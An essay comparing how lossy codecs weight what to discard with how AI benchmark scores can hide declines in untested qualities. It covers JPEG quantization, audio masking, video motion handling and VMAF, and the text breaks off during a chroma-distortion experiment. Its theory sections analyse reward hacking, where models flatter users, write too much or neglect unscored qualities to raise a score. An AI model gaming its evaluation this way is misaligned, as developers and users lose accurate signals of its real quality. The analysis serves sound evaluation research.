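# Perceptual codecs and AI benchmarks: how a weighted quality score can hide losses it does not measure

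## How codecs decide what to discard, and the comparison with AI benchmarks

A codec compresses a signal and reconstructs it afterwards. Lossless codecs reconstruct the original exactly, but most codecs in everyday use are lossy, which means they permanently discard some information. Examples include JPEG for photographs, MP3 for music and the H.26x family for video. Their designers choose what to discard through perceptual weighting, which allows more error where people are less likely to notice it.

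A benchmark suite is a set of tests whose results a developer or evaluator reports together for an AI model, often as a composite score, which is a weighted sum of the separate results. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model. A codec can shrink a film to a small fraction of its size while viewers still rate it as good, and a model may similarly keep or raise its score while getting worse at things the suite does not test. Whether this happens is an empirical question. The comparison is useful only to readers who know what a codec does, and popular accounts get part of that wrong.

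### Pictures: colour, frequency and rounding

A digital photograph usually starts as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The encoder, the part of the codec that compresses the image, converts these into one number for brightness, called luma, and two for colour, called chroma. This conversion loses almost nothing, but it lets the encoder discard more detail from colour than from brightness.

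The usual way to do so is chroma subsampling, which means storing colour at lower resolution. In full colour, a block of pixels two wide and two high needs four luma samples and four samples for each of the two chroma channels, 12 in all. Under the common scheme called 4:2:0, chroma has half the resolution in each direction, so the block needs four luma samples but only one sample for each chroma channel, 6 in all. *Digital Compression for Multimedia*, by Gibson, Berger and colleagues, gives the example of a picture 512 pixels square whose chroma channels shrink to 256 square, which halves the total from 786,432 samples to 393,216. The lower colour resolution causes some smearing where colours change abruptly. A border between magenta and green, for instance, can come out darker than it should.

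Codecs can store colour at a lower resolution than brightness because the eye resolves colour less finely, though the difference is smaller than people often suppose. According to *Does Colour Filling-In Account for Colour Perception in Natural Images?*, the finest black-and-white pattern that people can make out is only about twice as fine as the finest red-green one. Halving the colour resolution horizontally and vertically is therefore about as much as central vision justifies. Codecs could discard more colour detail away from the centre of gaze, where colour resolution falls faster than brightness resolution. *Resolution limit of the eye* reports that from the centre to 10 degrees out, resolution falls by a factor of 2.3 for brightness, 4.9 for red-green and 4.8 for yellow-violet.

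Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of eight by eight samples and applies the discrete cosine transform. This turns the 64 samples into 64 coefficients, each giving the amount of one pattern in the block. The patterns range from a flat average through broad stripes to the finest possible checkerboard. The transform is in principle lossless, and it separates coarse variation from fine detail. Most small patches of most photographs vary slowly, so a few coarse patterns account for nearly all of the content, and the coefficients of the fine patterns are close to zero.

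The encoder deliberately discards information through quantization, which means rounding numbers to fewer possible values. It divides each coefficient *F* by a step size *Q*, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result, which the decoder multiplies by *Q*. The rounding error is at most half of *Q*, so a larger step saves more space but allows larger errors. All the perceptual weighting is in the choice of step sizes, 64 for luma and 64 for chroma.

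The JPEG standard, ITU's *CCITT Rec. T.81* (1992), prints one example table of steps for luma and another for chroma. The luma steps range from 10 to 121 and are mostly small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. The chroma steps climb much faster, and 51 of the 64 are 99. The following table shows what these steps do to a coefficient of 40.

| Pattern | Luma step | Luma after decoding | Chroma step | Chroma after decoding |
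|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest horizontal variation | 11 | 44 | 18 | 36 |
| Medium detail in both directions | 29 | 29 | 99 | 0 |
| Finest detail in both directions | 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

The saving comes from the zeros. Gibson and colleagues work through an example block in which only five of the 64 coefficients are not zero. A short code indicating that all remaining coefficients are zero replaces the long run of zeros at the end. With their code tables, the block takes 39 bits, compared with 512 for the raw samples.

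These step sizes come from experiments on people. Gibson and colleagues trace both tables to viewing experiments that H. Lohscheller published in 1984. Rounding a coefficient adds faint copies of its pattern all over the picture, at random strengths. *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*, a later paper by Peterson, Ahumada and Watson, measured more directly how detectable such noise is, using test patterns of three sizes. Ideally, each step would be just small enough to keep its noise invisible.

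However, ITU provides the JPEG tables only as examples, outside the binding part of the standard, and warns that they may not suit a given application. It adds that halving all the values in the tables usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the source, which implies that a careful viewer can sometimes see the difference at the printed values. The right thresholds also depend on the display and the viewing distance.

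### Sound: masking

Audio codecs of the MP3 type depend on masking, the perceptual effect by which one part of a signal makes errors in another hard to notice. A compact disc stores each sample in 16 bits, and every bit removed makes the rounding noise about 6 decibels louder. Kohlrausch (2007) explains in *The perceptual basis for audio compression* that noise in the same frequency range as music becomes inaudible once it is about 6 decibels quieter than the music, and that a margin of 10 is more than enough. If the noise stayed that far below the music across the whole spectrum, about 2 bits per sample would be enough. The encoder therefore splits the sound into frequency bands, estimates for each short stretch how much noise the music will mask in each band, and distributes its bits to keep the rounding noise below that level. The 2-bit figure is a simplification, because a pure tone masks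 noise far less well than noise masks a tone. According to Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*, a tone may need a margin close to 30 decibels, which takes nearer 5 bits. Encoders must also handle sudden sounds, since noise spread over a window of 20 milliseconds or more can become audible just before a castanet strikes. With such refinements, Kohlrausch estimates that 92 kilobits per second, about a fifteenth of the original rate, gives CD-quality stereo in the great majority of conditions.

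### Video: what happens to motion

Successive frames of a film are mostly alike, so video codecs can predict a new frame from one already coded. For each block of the new frame, the encoder searches the coded frame for the most similar block. It stores how far the block has moved, called a motion vector, and any remaining difference. The decoder copies the old block to its new place and adds the difference. This avoids storing the same content twice, and information is lost only when the encoder quantizes the differences.

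Codecs use a lot of machinery to predict motion, but that doesn't mean they give motion more perceptual weight. Fast motion can make errors harder to see, and an encoder may then use fewer bits for detail in the moving parts. The common summary that codecs favour motion over colour is right about colour but misleading about motion.

slhck.info's *CRF Guide (Constant Rate Factor in x264, x265 and libvpx)* (2017), a practical manual for widely used video encoders, describes the default mode of two of them in these terms. A simpler mode would quantize every frame at the same strength, say 18. The default mode might raise this to 20 in frames with a lot of motion, compressing them harder, and lower it to 16 where little moves. The guide's reasoning is that viewers have time to inspect a still picture and no time to inspect a moving one. There is a limit, and the guide gives it: at an overall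 setting of around 30, blocks become visible in fast scenes.

Researchers disagree about how much motion hides errors, because the effect depends on whether the viewer's eyes follow the moving object. When the eyes stay still, a moving pattern sweeps across the retina and its fine detail blurs, but when they follow the object, its image stays nearly still on the retina and the detail remains visible. *Eye Movements And Coding Of Video Sequences* (Girod, 1988) concluded from two simple experiments that neither blurring moving areas as a general rule nor adding noise to them is justified, because smooth tracking reduces or removes the masking that motion would otherwise provide. *Spatiotemporal sensitivity and visual attention for efficient rendering of dynamic environments* cites measurements by Daly in which people cleanly followed even fast targets, at up to 80 degrees per second.

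*A Novel Approach for Video Quantization Using the Spatiotemporal Frequency Characteristics* (Petljanski and Marques, 2005) took the opposite side, arguing that the eye can track perfectly only when movement is smooth and predictable and the scene is simple, which is seldom true of real scenes. The paper's encoder calculates how fast each pattern in a block would flicker at a fixed point on the retina. For a pattern with horizontal and vertical frequencies *f*x and *f*y, in a block moving with velocities *v*x and *v*y, the flicker rate is the absolute value of *f*x*v*x + *f*y*v*y. Diagonal stripes moving at right angles to their own direction might flicker at 60 cycles per second, which leaves about a tenth of their visible contrast. If the same stripes move along their own length, they do not flicker and lose no visible contrast. So even on this theory, motion hides only the detail that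 runs across the direction of travel, and the encoder quantizes that detail more coarsely.

Petljanski and Marques tried the method on one standard test clip. It saved 7 per cent of the bits in a frame with little movement, 18 per cent in a frame where a man moves his hand, and 52 per cent during a camera pan. The damage to the hand was plain in a still frame, but they reported that an observer does not perceive it at normal speed. They describe no formal panel of viewers, and their largest saving comes from a pan, which eyes can often follow, so Girod's objection applies most strongly there. Adzic, Cohen and Vetro (2014) provide better support in *Temporal Perceptual Coding Using a Visual Acuity Model*. They built a model of visual acuity into HEVC, a newer video codec, and saved up to 45 per cent of the bits at the same subjective quality. It seems that codecs can often use coarser detail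 in fast motion without viewers noticing, but the gain varies widely between scenes and shrinks whenever the viewer tracks the moving object.

### Matching the parts

In the comparison, the encoder corresponds to the process that produces the model, which may be training or the compression of an already trained model. One way to compress a model is quantization, which for a model means rounding its internal numbers to fewer possible values. The bit budget, the limited number of bits a codec may use, corresponds to any limited resource, such as training effort, model size or memory. The viewer corresponds to the user, and the quality metric, a formula that predicts how good a compressed signal will seem to people, corresponds to the benchmark suite.

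Model compression fits this scheme better than training does. A compressed model, like a compressed film, has an original, so anyone with both models can compare their answers to the same questions. A model in training has no finished original to compare it with, and its developers want it to differ from any predecessor, so a difference is not by itself a loss. A codec also can't use the same bit for both luma and chroma, whereas training a model on one skill sometimes improves another and sometimes competes with it.

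In a codec, the weighting that decides what to keep is separate from the weighting used to check the result. Step sizes and motion rules determine what survives, and a quality metric then grades the output. The two weightings can conflict, as in a case described by a guide on slhck.info. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, is an old metric that compares two pictures pixel by pixel and makes no allowance for motion. When an encoder moves bits from fast scenes to still ones, PSNR drops slightly, but according to the guide the video looks as good or better. In this case, the encoder's weighting is better than the metric's. The guide favors metrics closer to perception, such as VMAF, a formula that predicts viewers' ratings.

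Similarly, the qualities a model keeps depend on its training data, its training objective and the method of any later compression, while a benchmark suite checks only the qualities its tests cover. A quality that the suite doesn't test can still survive, because the training data contain plenty of it or because it depends on the same abilities as the qualities that are tested. The suite acts like a table of step sizes only if developers use its score to choose a training mix, pick one candidate over another or decide how hard to compress. Otherwise, the suite may miss a loss but has not caused it, so evidence that a benchmark missed a decline is not enough to show that optimising for the benchmark produced it.

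### Three things that can happen to an unscored quality

People who worry about aspects of performance that an evaluation does not score often speak of "loss". The word covers three situations that call for different evidence. Suppose a benchmark suite contains no Welsh, and the current version of a model answers 70 of 100 Welsh questions correctly.

If the next version answers 60, performance in Welsh has declined in absolute terms. This is the easiest case to establish, because it only requires keeping the old version, or its answers, and running the same questions again. The codec equivalent is saving a photograph again at a lower quality setting.

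If the next version answers 72, its Welsh has improved, but perhaps by less than it could have. The same training effort, divided differently, might have brought it to 80. Similarly, a new video codec might use all the bits it saves to sharpen luma and leave colour as it was. Comparing the model with its previous version cannot reveal the missed improvement. That would require a second model, trained with the same resources towards a different mixture of goals, and few organisations will pay for one just to find out.

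The remaining possibility is that Welsh falls to 60 and nobody needs it. The measurement is the same as in absolute decline, and only the consequences differ. Good codecs aim for this kind of loss: they discard colour detail finer than the eye can resolve, which leaves no viewer worse off. Showing that a model's loss is harmless requires knowing something about its users, which a test of the model alone cannot supply. A harmless loss can also become harmful without any change in the model, as when a Welsh council buys access to a model with weak Welsh. Similarly, the coarse hand in Petljanski and Marques's clip may do no harm to someone watching at normal speed, but it matters to someone who pauses the film to look at the hand.

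### Where the weights come from

The two fields differ mainly in where their weights come from. JPEG uses large chroma steps because people looking at pictures failed to notice coarse colour, and audio encoders allow noise under loud music because listeners could not hear it. The weights in a benchmark suite usually have no such basis and often reflect what is easy to test. A question with one correct answer, which a program can mark, is easy to write and to rerun on every new model. It is much harder to measure whether a model stays patient through a long conversation or admits doubt at the right moment. If a suite takes a plain average of its tests, the weight of each quality depends on how many tests somebody found it practical to build, and a quality with no tests has zero weight.

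The contrast is one of degree. Some benchmark designers do start from tasks that people want done, and perceptual weights are reliable only under conditions like those of the experiments behind them. Brandenburg and colleagues recall coding Suzanne Vega's song "Tom's Diner", which is almost monophonic. A single-channel encoder handled it well, but two such encoders, one for each stereo channel, used twice the bits and sounded much worse. The masking estimates that worked for one channel failed for two because the rounding noise differed between left and right. The noise seemed to spread across the room while the voice stayed in the middle, so listeners could hear it separately from the voice.

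But those engineers could find their mistake by listening, and they had a theory of hearing to explain it. A small weight in a perceptual codec is fallible evidence that people will hardly notice the loss. A quality may be missing from a benchmark suite because users don't care about it or because it was too expensive to test, so its absence is not evidence that users would hardly notice losing it.

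## Theory: what happens to a quality that the score leaves out

When resources are scarce, a quality with a very small weight can do as badly as one with no weight, but only the weighted one improves as resources grow. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that calculates the smallest error any codec could achieve with a given number of bits, gives an exact version of this result for idealised signals. Economists and AI researchers have built similar but less exact models of workers and AI systems. Several conclusions from these models assume that qualities are separate and compete for a fixed resource.

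### How weights divide a bit budget

Suppose a signal has several independent components, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A component's variance is its average squared distance from its mean. A decoder that receives no bits about a component can output the mean, so the average squared error never needs to exceed the variance. *Rate Distortion Theory*, a textbook chapter by Cover and Thomas (1991), shows that each bit can then cut this error to a quarter of its previous value. Reducing the error from the variance *v* to a smaller value *d* takes ½ log₂(*v*/*d*) bits. Codecs can approach this limit only by encoding long runs of values together. If a codec rounds values one at a time, a single bit leaves an error of 36 per cent of the variance instead of 25.

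Now give each component a weight *w* and look for the division of bits that minimises the weighted sum of the errors. A small fraction of a bit removes a fixed proportion of a component's error, so it lowers the weighted sum by an amount proportional to *w* × *d*. If *w* × *d* is larger for one component than for another, moving some bits to it lowers the sum further. In the best division, *w* × *d* must therefore have the same value for every component that receives bits. Call that value θ. Since no error needs to exceed the variance, the rule is

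*d* = min(*v*, θ/*w*),

where θ falls as the bit budget grows. Cover and Thomas derive the version with equal weights and call it reverse water-filling. The variances are like columns of different heights standing in water of depth θ, and a column that lies wholly under water gets no bits.

The following table applies the rule to two components, each with a variance of 16, that share 4 bits.

| Weights | Bits | Errors |
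|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 2 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.0625 and 16 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 0.0625 and 16 |

With 4 bits, a relative weight of one thousandth gives the same result as zero weight. With 8 bits, the component with the tiny weight gets about 1.5 bits and its error falls from 16 to 2. A component with zero weight still has an error of 16, however many bits are available. JPEG gives fine colour detail a small weight rather than zero, so a higher quality setting brings the detail back.

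Similar mathematics applies to compressing language models. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) derives the weighted rule for quantizing a model's parameters, the stored numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. An error in a parameter does more damage if the inputs it multiplies are usually strong, so the rule weights errors by input strength. Developers estimate that strength by running a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. The ideal allocation gives no bits to components with very weak inputs, so they become zero. If the calibration data lacked some kind of text, compression could therefore erase whatever only that text uses. Current practice is less drastic. According to Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, the popular method GPTQ spends bits equally, and their own analysis mostly assumes a budget large enough to give every component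 some bits.

### When one component can be estimated from another

The table applies to independent components. Suppose instead that the two components have a correlation of 0.9, and that the codec again uses all 4 bits for the first. The decoder can then estimate the second component from the first. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the second component's variance, which leaves an error of 3.04 out of 16. The small error in the first component adds another 0.05, so the second component's error is about 3.1, although the codec used no bits for it.

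Information theorists study a more general version of this problem, called indirect source coding, in which the encoder must describe a signal it cannot observe directly. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) estimates the hidden signal from what the encoder observes and then compresses the estimate. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, a weighted form of reverse water-filling still gives the best allocation.

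Correlation has to be high to help much. The next table gives the error of the second component when it has zero weight and when the two weights are equal, still with 4 bits.

| Correlation | Error with zero weight | Error with equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two components removes only a quarter of the neglected component's error. Even at 0.9, that error is about seven times what it would be with equal weights. Extra bits for the first component hardly help, since they can remove only the 0.05.

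Another problem with applying this to AI is that two qualities of AI models may correlate only because of how developers trained earlier models. Optimising hard for one quality may then weaken the correlation that made it a good guide to the other. In a codec, the correlation is a property of the signal, and compression cannot change it.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to teach the basic skills that the tests cover at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

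In the main version of the model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task is an hour less for the others. A bonus for a measured task can then increase total effort, but it also draws effort away from unmeasured tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into those. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

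This result also assumes that people are willing to do some work without a bonus. Up to a point, a builder on a fixed wage has no preference between the tasks and will divide the time as the owner asks. An AI system has no such willingness unless earlier training produced it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that human workers have their own preferences, whereas designers set an AI system's goal, but they still think the economic result applies to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers. A weaker reward for arriving quickly may therefore produce better driving overall.

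The conclusion reverses when the tasks help each other. Suppose one more unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school, and the school can measure basic skills perfectly. The best bonus for basic skills in the model is then 1 − *c*, where *c* is how much harder a unit of effort on basic skills makes further effort on higher skills, divided by how much harder a unit of effort on higher skills makes it. If the skills compete and *c* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If they support each other and *c* is −0.5, it is 1.5. If *c* is 0.5 but higher skills are worth three times as much, the best bonus is −0.5, so the school should discourage teaching basic skills even though it values them. The model can therefore support either side of the argument about test-based pay, depending on how the skills interact.

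### Omitted attributes at their floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion without modeling a worker's preferences. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, each with a minimum possible value, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A machine repeatedly adjusts the attributes to increase a proxy, a score that depends on only some of them. If this process settles at a final state, every attribute the score omits ends at its minimum.

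In the final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise a scored attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. The argument holds however important the omitted attribute is to the person.

Their example is a system that recommends content on a social network. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. The system then sets the two scored attributes to about 7.07 each and the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls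 from 20 to 14.1.

Whether the total falls depends on where the system starts. If all four attributes begin at 2, the total is 8, and optimising the same proxy raises it to 14.1. The person is better off overall, even though the two omitted attributes fall from 2 to zero. The order of changes also affects when harm occurs. The machine might first use the spare resource to raise each scored attribute from 2 to 6.78, which brings the total to 17.6 without lowering the other two. To gain the last 0.6 points of proxy, it must then reduce each omitted attribute from 2 to zero, a combined loss of 4. The proxy rises throughout, but the total falls from 17.6 to 14.1 in this second stage.

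A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation ends arbitrarily badly: trade-offs must become steadily worse as they go further, and at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the social network as a case that meets their conditions, but with floors at zero the total cannot be negative. Lower floors would not change this, because −3 and 3 have the same square, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resource instead of freeing it. Many unscored qualities of AI models also have natural floors. For example, the number of Welsh questions a model answers correctly cannot fall below zero. The harm that a model can do by giving dangerous advice has no such obvious limit.

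One remedy in the same paper is to require the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in total value, and in the example that starts from 2, the process would stop at 17.6. But the machine or a person must first identify those attributes. Another remedy is for people to change the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes where improvement is worth most. This guarantees progress only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and does not waste the resources it frees.

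### A model built for AI evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic theory to AI directly. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. They begin with five axioms:

- The quality of an output has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The system responds to the evaluation.
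- Its resources are limited.
- Combining tools creates new dimensions of quality.

Wang and Huang describe the axioms as hard to deny, but their proofs also need assumptions that are easier to question. They assume that each quality depends only on the effort put into it, and that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities. For an unscored quality, the effective weight in that sum is (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is the quality's true value to the designer and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. For a scored quality, the effective weight is λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is the reward the evaluation gives it. The term with *w* corresponds to the builder's willingness to follow instructions.

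Wang and Huang define the distortion index as a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. It is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. They prove that an unscored quality never gets more effort than it would under the best allocation of the same budget, and that it gets strictly less if every quality gets some effort. The proof is sound given the assumptions. Unscored qualities lose the most weight relative to the rest, and because the budget is fixed, any effort they lose goes to scored qualities.

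The paper makes further claims about the index that do not hold in general. One is that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, which the paper uses to explain why models flatter users and write too much. As a counterexample, take three qualities of equal true value, with rewards of 10 and 1.5 on the first two and none on the third. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality equal twice the square root of the effort it receives. The second quality's index is then 1.25. The best division of 30 units of effort is 10 each, but the system spends about 28.3 on the first quality, 1.5 on the second and 0.2 on the third. The second gets far too little because nearly all the effort goes to the first. The index also ranks qualities by effort only if their true values are equal.

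### Does more capability mean worse coverage?

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking becomes worse without limit as AI agents gain tools. They first count the dimensions of quality that an agent has. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one dimension, an agent with 10 tools has 55 and an agent with 100 has 5,050. If evaluators run five tests per tool, each for a different dimension, their coverage falls from 91 per cent with 10 tools to 10 per cent with 100. As agents gain more tools, coverage shrinks towards zero unless the number of tests grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

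The next claim is that lower coverage means greater distortion, but its proof cites an earlier result that does not contain it. A simple case shows the gap. Suppose all qualities have a true value of 1, every scored quality has a reward of 2, and λ and the square-root rule are the same as before.

| Share of qualities scored | Effort on each unscored quality, relative to the best allocation | Total value, relative to the best allocation |
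|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 98% |
| 25% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 56% | 89% |
| 1% | 93% | 98% |

Each unscored quality does worst when nearly all the others are scored, because the budget is then shared with many qualities that the score favours. As the share of scored qualities approaches zero, those few qualities can take up little of the budget. The loss in total value is largest when the share is somewhere between these extremes.

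The claim that distortion increases as coverage shrinks does hold under an extra assumption, which is that the rewards on scored qualities rise as those qualities become rarer, so that total reward grows in proportion to the total number of qualities. If total reward equals the number of qualities, total value at 1 per cent coverage would be about a fifth of the best possible. Whether agents with more tools face such concentrated rewards depends on how developers train them.

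Wang and Huang also answer the objection that one overall judgement could cover everything, replying that a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But the designer's objective in their model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. A composite score with the right weights would cause no distortion, so the distortion comes from wrong weights, especially weights of zero, rather than from adding results together.

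### Under-investment, decline and shared causes

In Wang and Huang's model, a quality gets "too little" effort when it gets less than it would under the best use of the same budget. As in the earlier Welsh example, the loss is a missed improvement, and the quality need not get worse. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is scored. With the numbers from the table above, a system that follows the score divides its effort 9 to 1 in favor of the scored quality. If the previous version spent 5 units of effort on each quality, and a new version has 60 units and follows the score, the new version spends 54 on the scored quality and 6 on the other. The unscored quality improves because it gets 6 units instead of 5, but the best use of the budget would have given it 30.

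Under-investment in an unscored quality therefore need not make it decline when the budget is growing, provided that the quality has some effective weight. If its weight is exactly zero and nothing else supports it, a growing budget does not help it, as with the codec component whose error stayed at 16.

A quality that the score leaves out can still improve if it shares a cause with one that is scored. Suppose that training consists of three activities. General practice in reasoning improves both a scored and an unscored quality, drilling for the test improves only the scored one, and a third activity improves only the unscored one. Each activity adds twice the square root of the effort spent on it to the qualities it improves. If both qualities count equally, the best way to divide 6 units of effort among the three activities is 4, 1 and 1, and both qualities reach 6. A developer who cares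 only about the score would choose 3, 3 and 0, which raises the scored quality to 6.9 and lowers the unscored one to 3.5. The unscored quality stays well above zero because general practice improves it too. With 18 units, the same developer would bring it back to 6, and with more than 18 it would rise above 6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that the machine can lower an omitted quality without lowering the others, then use the freed resources to raise the score. The conclusion that omitted qualities fall to their minimum therefore fails when the activities that raise the score also support those qualities. For example, if reducing a model's honesty always damaged the reasoning that the benchmark tests, optimising for the score would not favour reducing it.

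A weaker conclusion holds even when qualities share causes. Suppose the score values the scored qualities correctly and omits the rest. The allocation that maximises the score does at least as well on the scored qualities as the best overall allocation. If it also did better on the unscored qualities taken together, its total would be higher than that of the best allocation, which is impossible. The unscored qualities as a group can therefore never do better than under the best allocation, though they may do equally well. Wang and Huang go further, stating without proof that correlation between qualities reduces under-investment but does not remove it, as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with every scored one. There are exceptions. For instance, if the score greatly overvalues reasoning, an unscored quality that depends mainly on reasoning can receive more support than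 it would under the best allocation.

### Goodhart's law and choosing between candidates

These models divide effort during training, but developers also use scores to choose between finished candidates. Discussions of that practice often invoke Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's more familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

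El-Mhamdi and Hoang test Goodhart's law in a model where the measure equals the true goal plus an independent error. They ask whether the measure can still be used to distinguish good candidates from bad ones when only those with the highest measure are kept. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure loses its value very slowly as selection becomes stricter. With an overall correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, it stays useful until selection is as strict as one candidate in tens of billions. The expected goal also keeps rising with the measure. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the top candidates may be there mainly because of their errors. Among them, the measure and the goal can then be negatively correlated, so that further selection does harm. For such cases, they suggest that with an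 overall correlation of 0.99 it may be counter-productive to keep fewer than the top 14 per cent. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can check how the errors behave. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, though they acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. Their premise is reasonable, but not knowing how the errors behave is not evidence that extreme errors are common.

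Independent error is a poor model of an omitted quality in any case. If the goal is the sum of a scored and an unscored quality, the error is the unscored quality, which is not independent of the goal. The effect of selection on that quality then depends on how it correlates with the score among the candidates. Suppose both follow bell curves and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. Its score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If the correlation is 0.5, the expected unscored quality of the chosen candidate is 1.25 standard deviations above average. With no correlation it is average, and with a correlation of −0.5 it is 1.25 below.

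The correlation between two qualities therefore depends on which models are compared. Most qualities tend to rise together across models with very different budgets, because a larger budget can improve all of them. When candidates have the same budget, more effort on one quality may mean less on another, so the correlation can be negative. Researchers have usually measured correlations between benchmarks across models that differ greatly in size and training. A strong positive correlation across such models does not guarantee that the top scorer among a dozen versions of one model will be even average in other respects.

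## Tests on video and image codecs: losses that the quality score missed

These ideas are practical to test on codecs, because anyone who doubts a quality score can show people the pictures and ask them to judge the quality. Researchers have done this repeatedly with VMAF, the video quality metric mentioned earlier, which Netflix developed with university partners and released as open source. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a de facto standard in the video industry. Netflix uses it to compare codecs and to decide how to encode a title within a given number of bits. Engineers therefore choose between encodes by their VMAF scores, much as AI developers choose between models by their benchmark scores. For its first ten years, the standard VMAF score took no account of colour.

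### How VMAF v0 predicts a rating

VMAF v0, the generation before the June 2026 models, predicts the average rating that a panel of viewers would give a video, known as the mean opinion score. *Perceptual Video Quality Prediction Emphasizing Chroma Distortions* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) lists the six features it uses, all computed from luma. Four measure visual information fidelity (VIF), each at a different scale, from fine detail to coarse. The fifth, the detail loss metric (DLM), estimates how much of the original's detail survives. The sixth is the average difference between consecutive frames, a rough measure of motion.

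Netflix used ratings from people to combine these six numbers into one score. According to slides from the conference ACM Mile-High Video, viewers rated clips on a scale from "bad" to "excellent", and Netflix mapped the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. It then used a machine-learning method called support vector regression to fit a formula that predicts the ratings from the six numbers. The training set contained 522 videos with varying amounts of compression and reduced resolution. The weights therefore come from viewers, as they do in a good codec, but they reflect only how viewers judged those kinds of damage.

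The VIF calculation matters for what follows. It treats the eye as a noisy channel and asks how much information about the original gets through when someone watches the compressed version instead. For a single patch of the picture, let *r* be the strength of the detail relative to the eye's own noise. Suppose the codec multiplies the detail by a gain *g* and adds noise *n*, also measured relative to the eye's noise. Then

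VIF = log₂(1 + *g*²*r*/(1 + *n*)) / log₂(1 + *r*).

An untouched patch has a gain of 1 and no added noise, so its VIF is 1. For a patch with *r* = 15, VIF falls to 0.85 if compression weakens the detail to 80 per cent of its original strength. If someone instead increases the contrast by half, the gain is 1.5 and VIF rises to 1.28, which is higher than the value for a perfect copy.

DLM can also exceed 1. It compares the detail in the new picture with the detail in the original, at several sizes and in several directions, and normally counts no more detail than the original had. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains that the formula lifts this limit when horizontal and vertical detail have grown in nearly the same proportion, which it treats as contrast enhancement. Both features thus allow for a processed video looking better than its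 source, which sometimes happens.

### Making only the colour worse

A metric that ignores colour can still predict colour damage if colour and brightness usually deteriorate together, and ordinary encoders more or less ensure that they do. In HEVC, for instance, the encoder derives the strength of chroma quantization from the luma setting, and the standard limits how far an operator can move the two apart. The correlated components in the theory above are similar, since a decoder could estimate one from the other. Here, though, the correlation comes from the encoder's settings, so someone can change it.

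Chen and colleagues removed the limit from an HEVC encoder and compressed 21 short clips from Netflix films and shows. The settings run up to 51, and every increase of 6 doubles the rounding step. The researchers set luma to 15, 29 or 35 and, for each, used several chroma settings from about the same value up to 51. With the originals, this made 210 videos. The 34 viewers, roughly half of them experts in image or video engineering, watched the videos one at a time on a laptop and rated each on a sliding bar.

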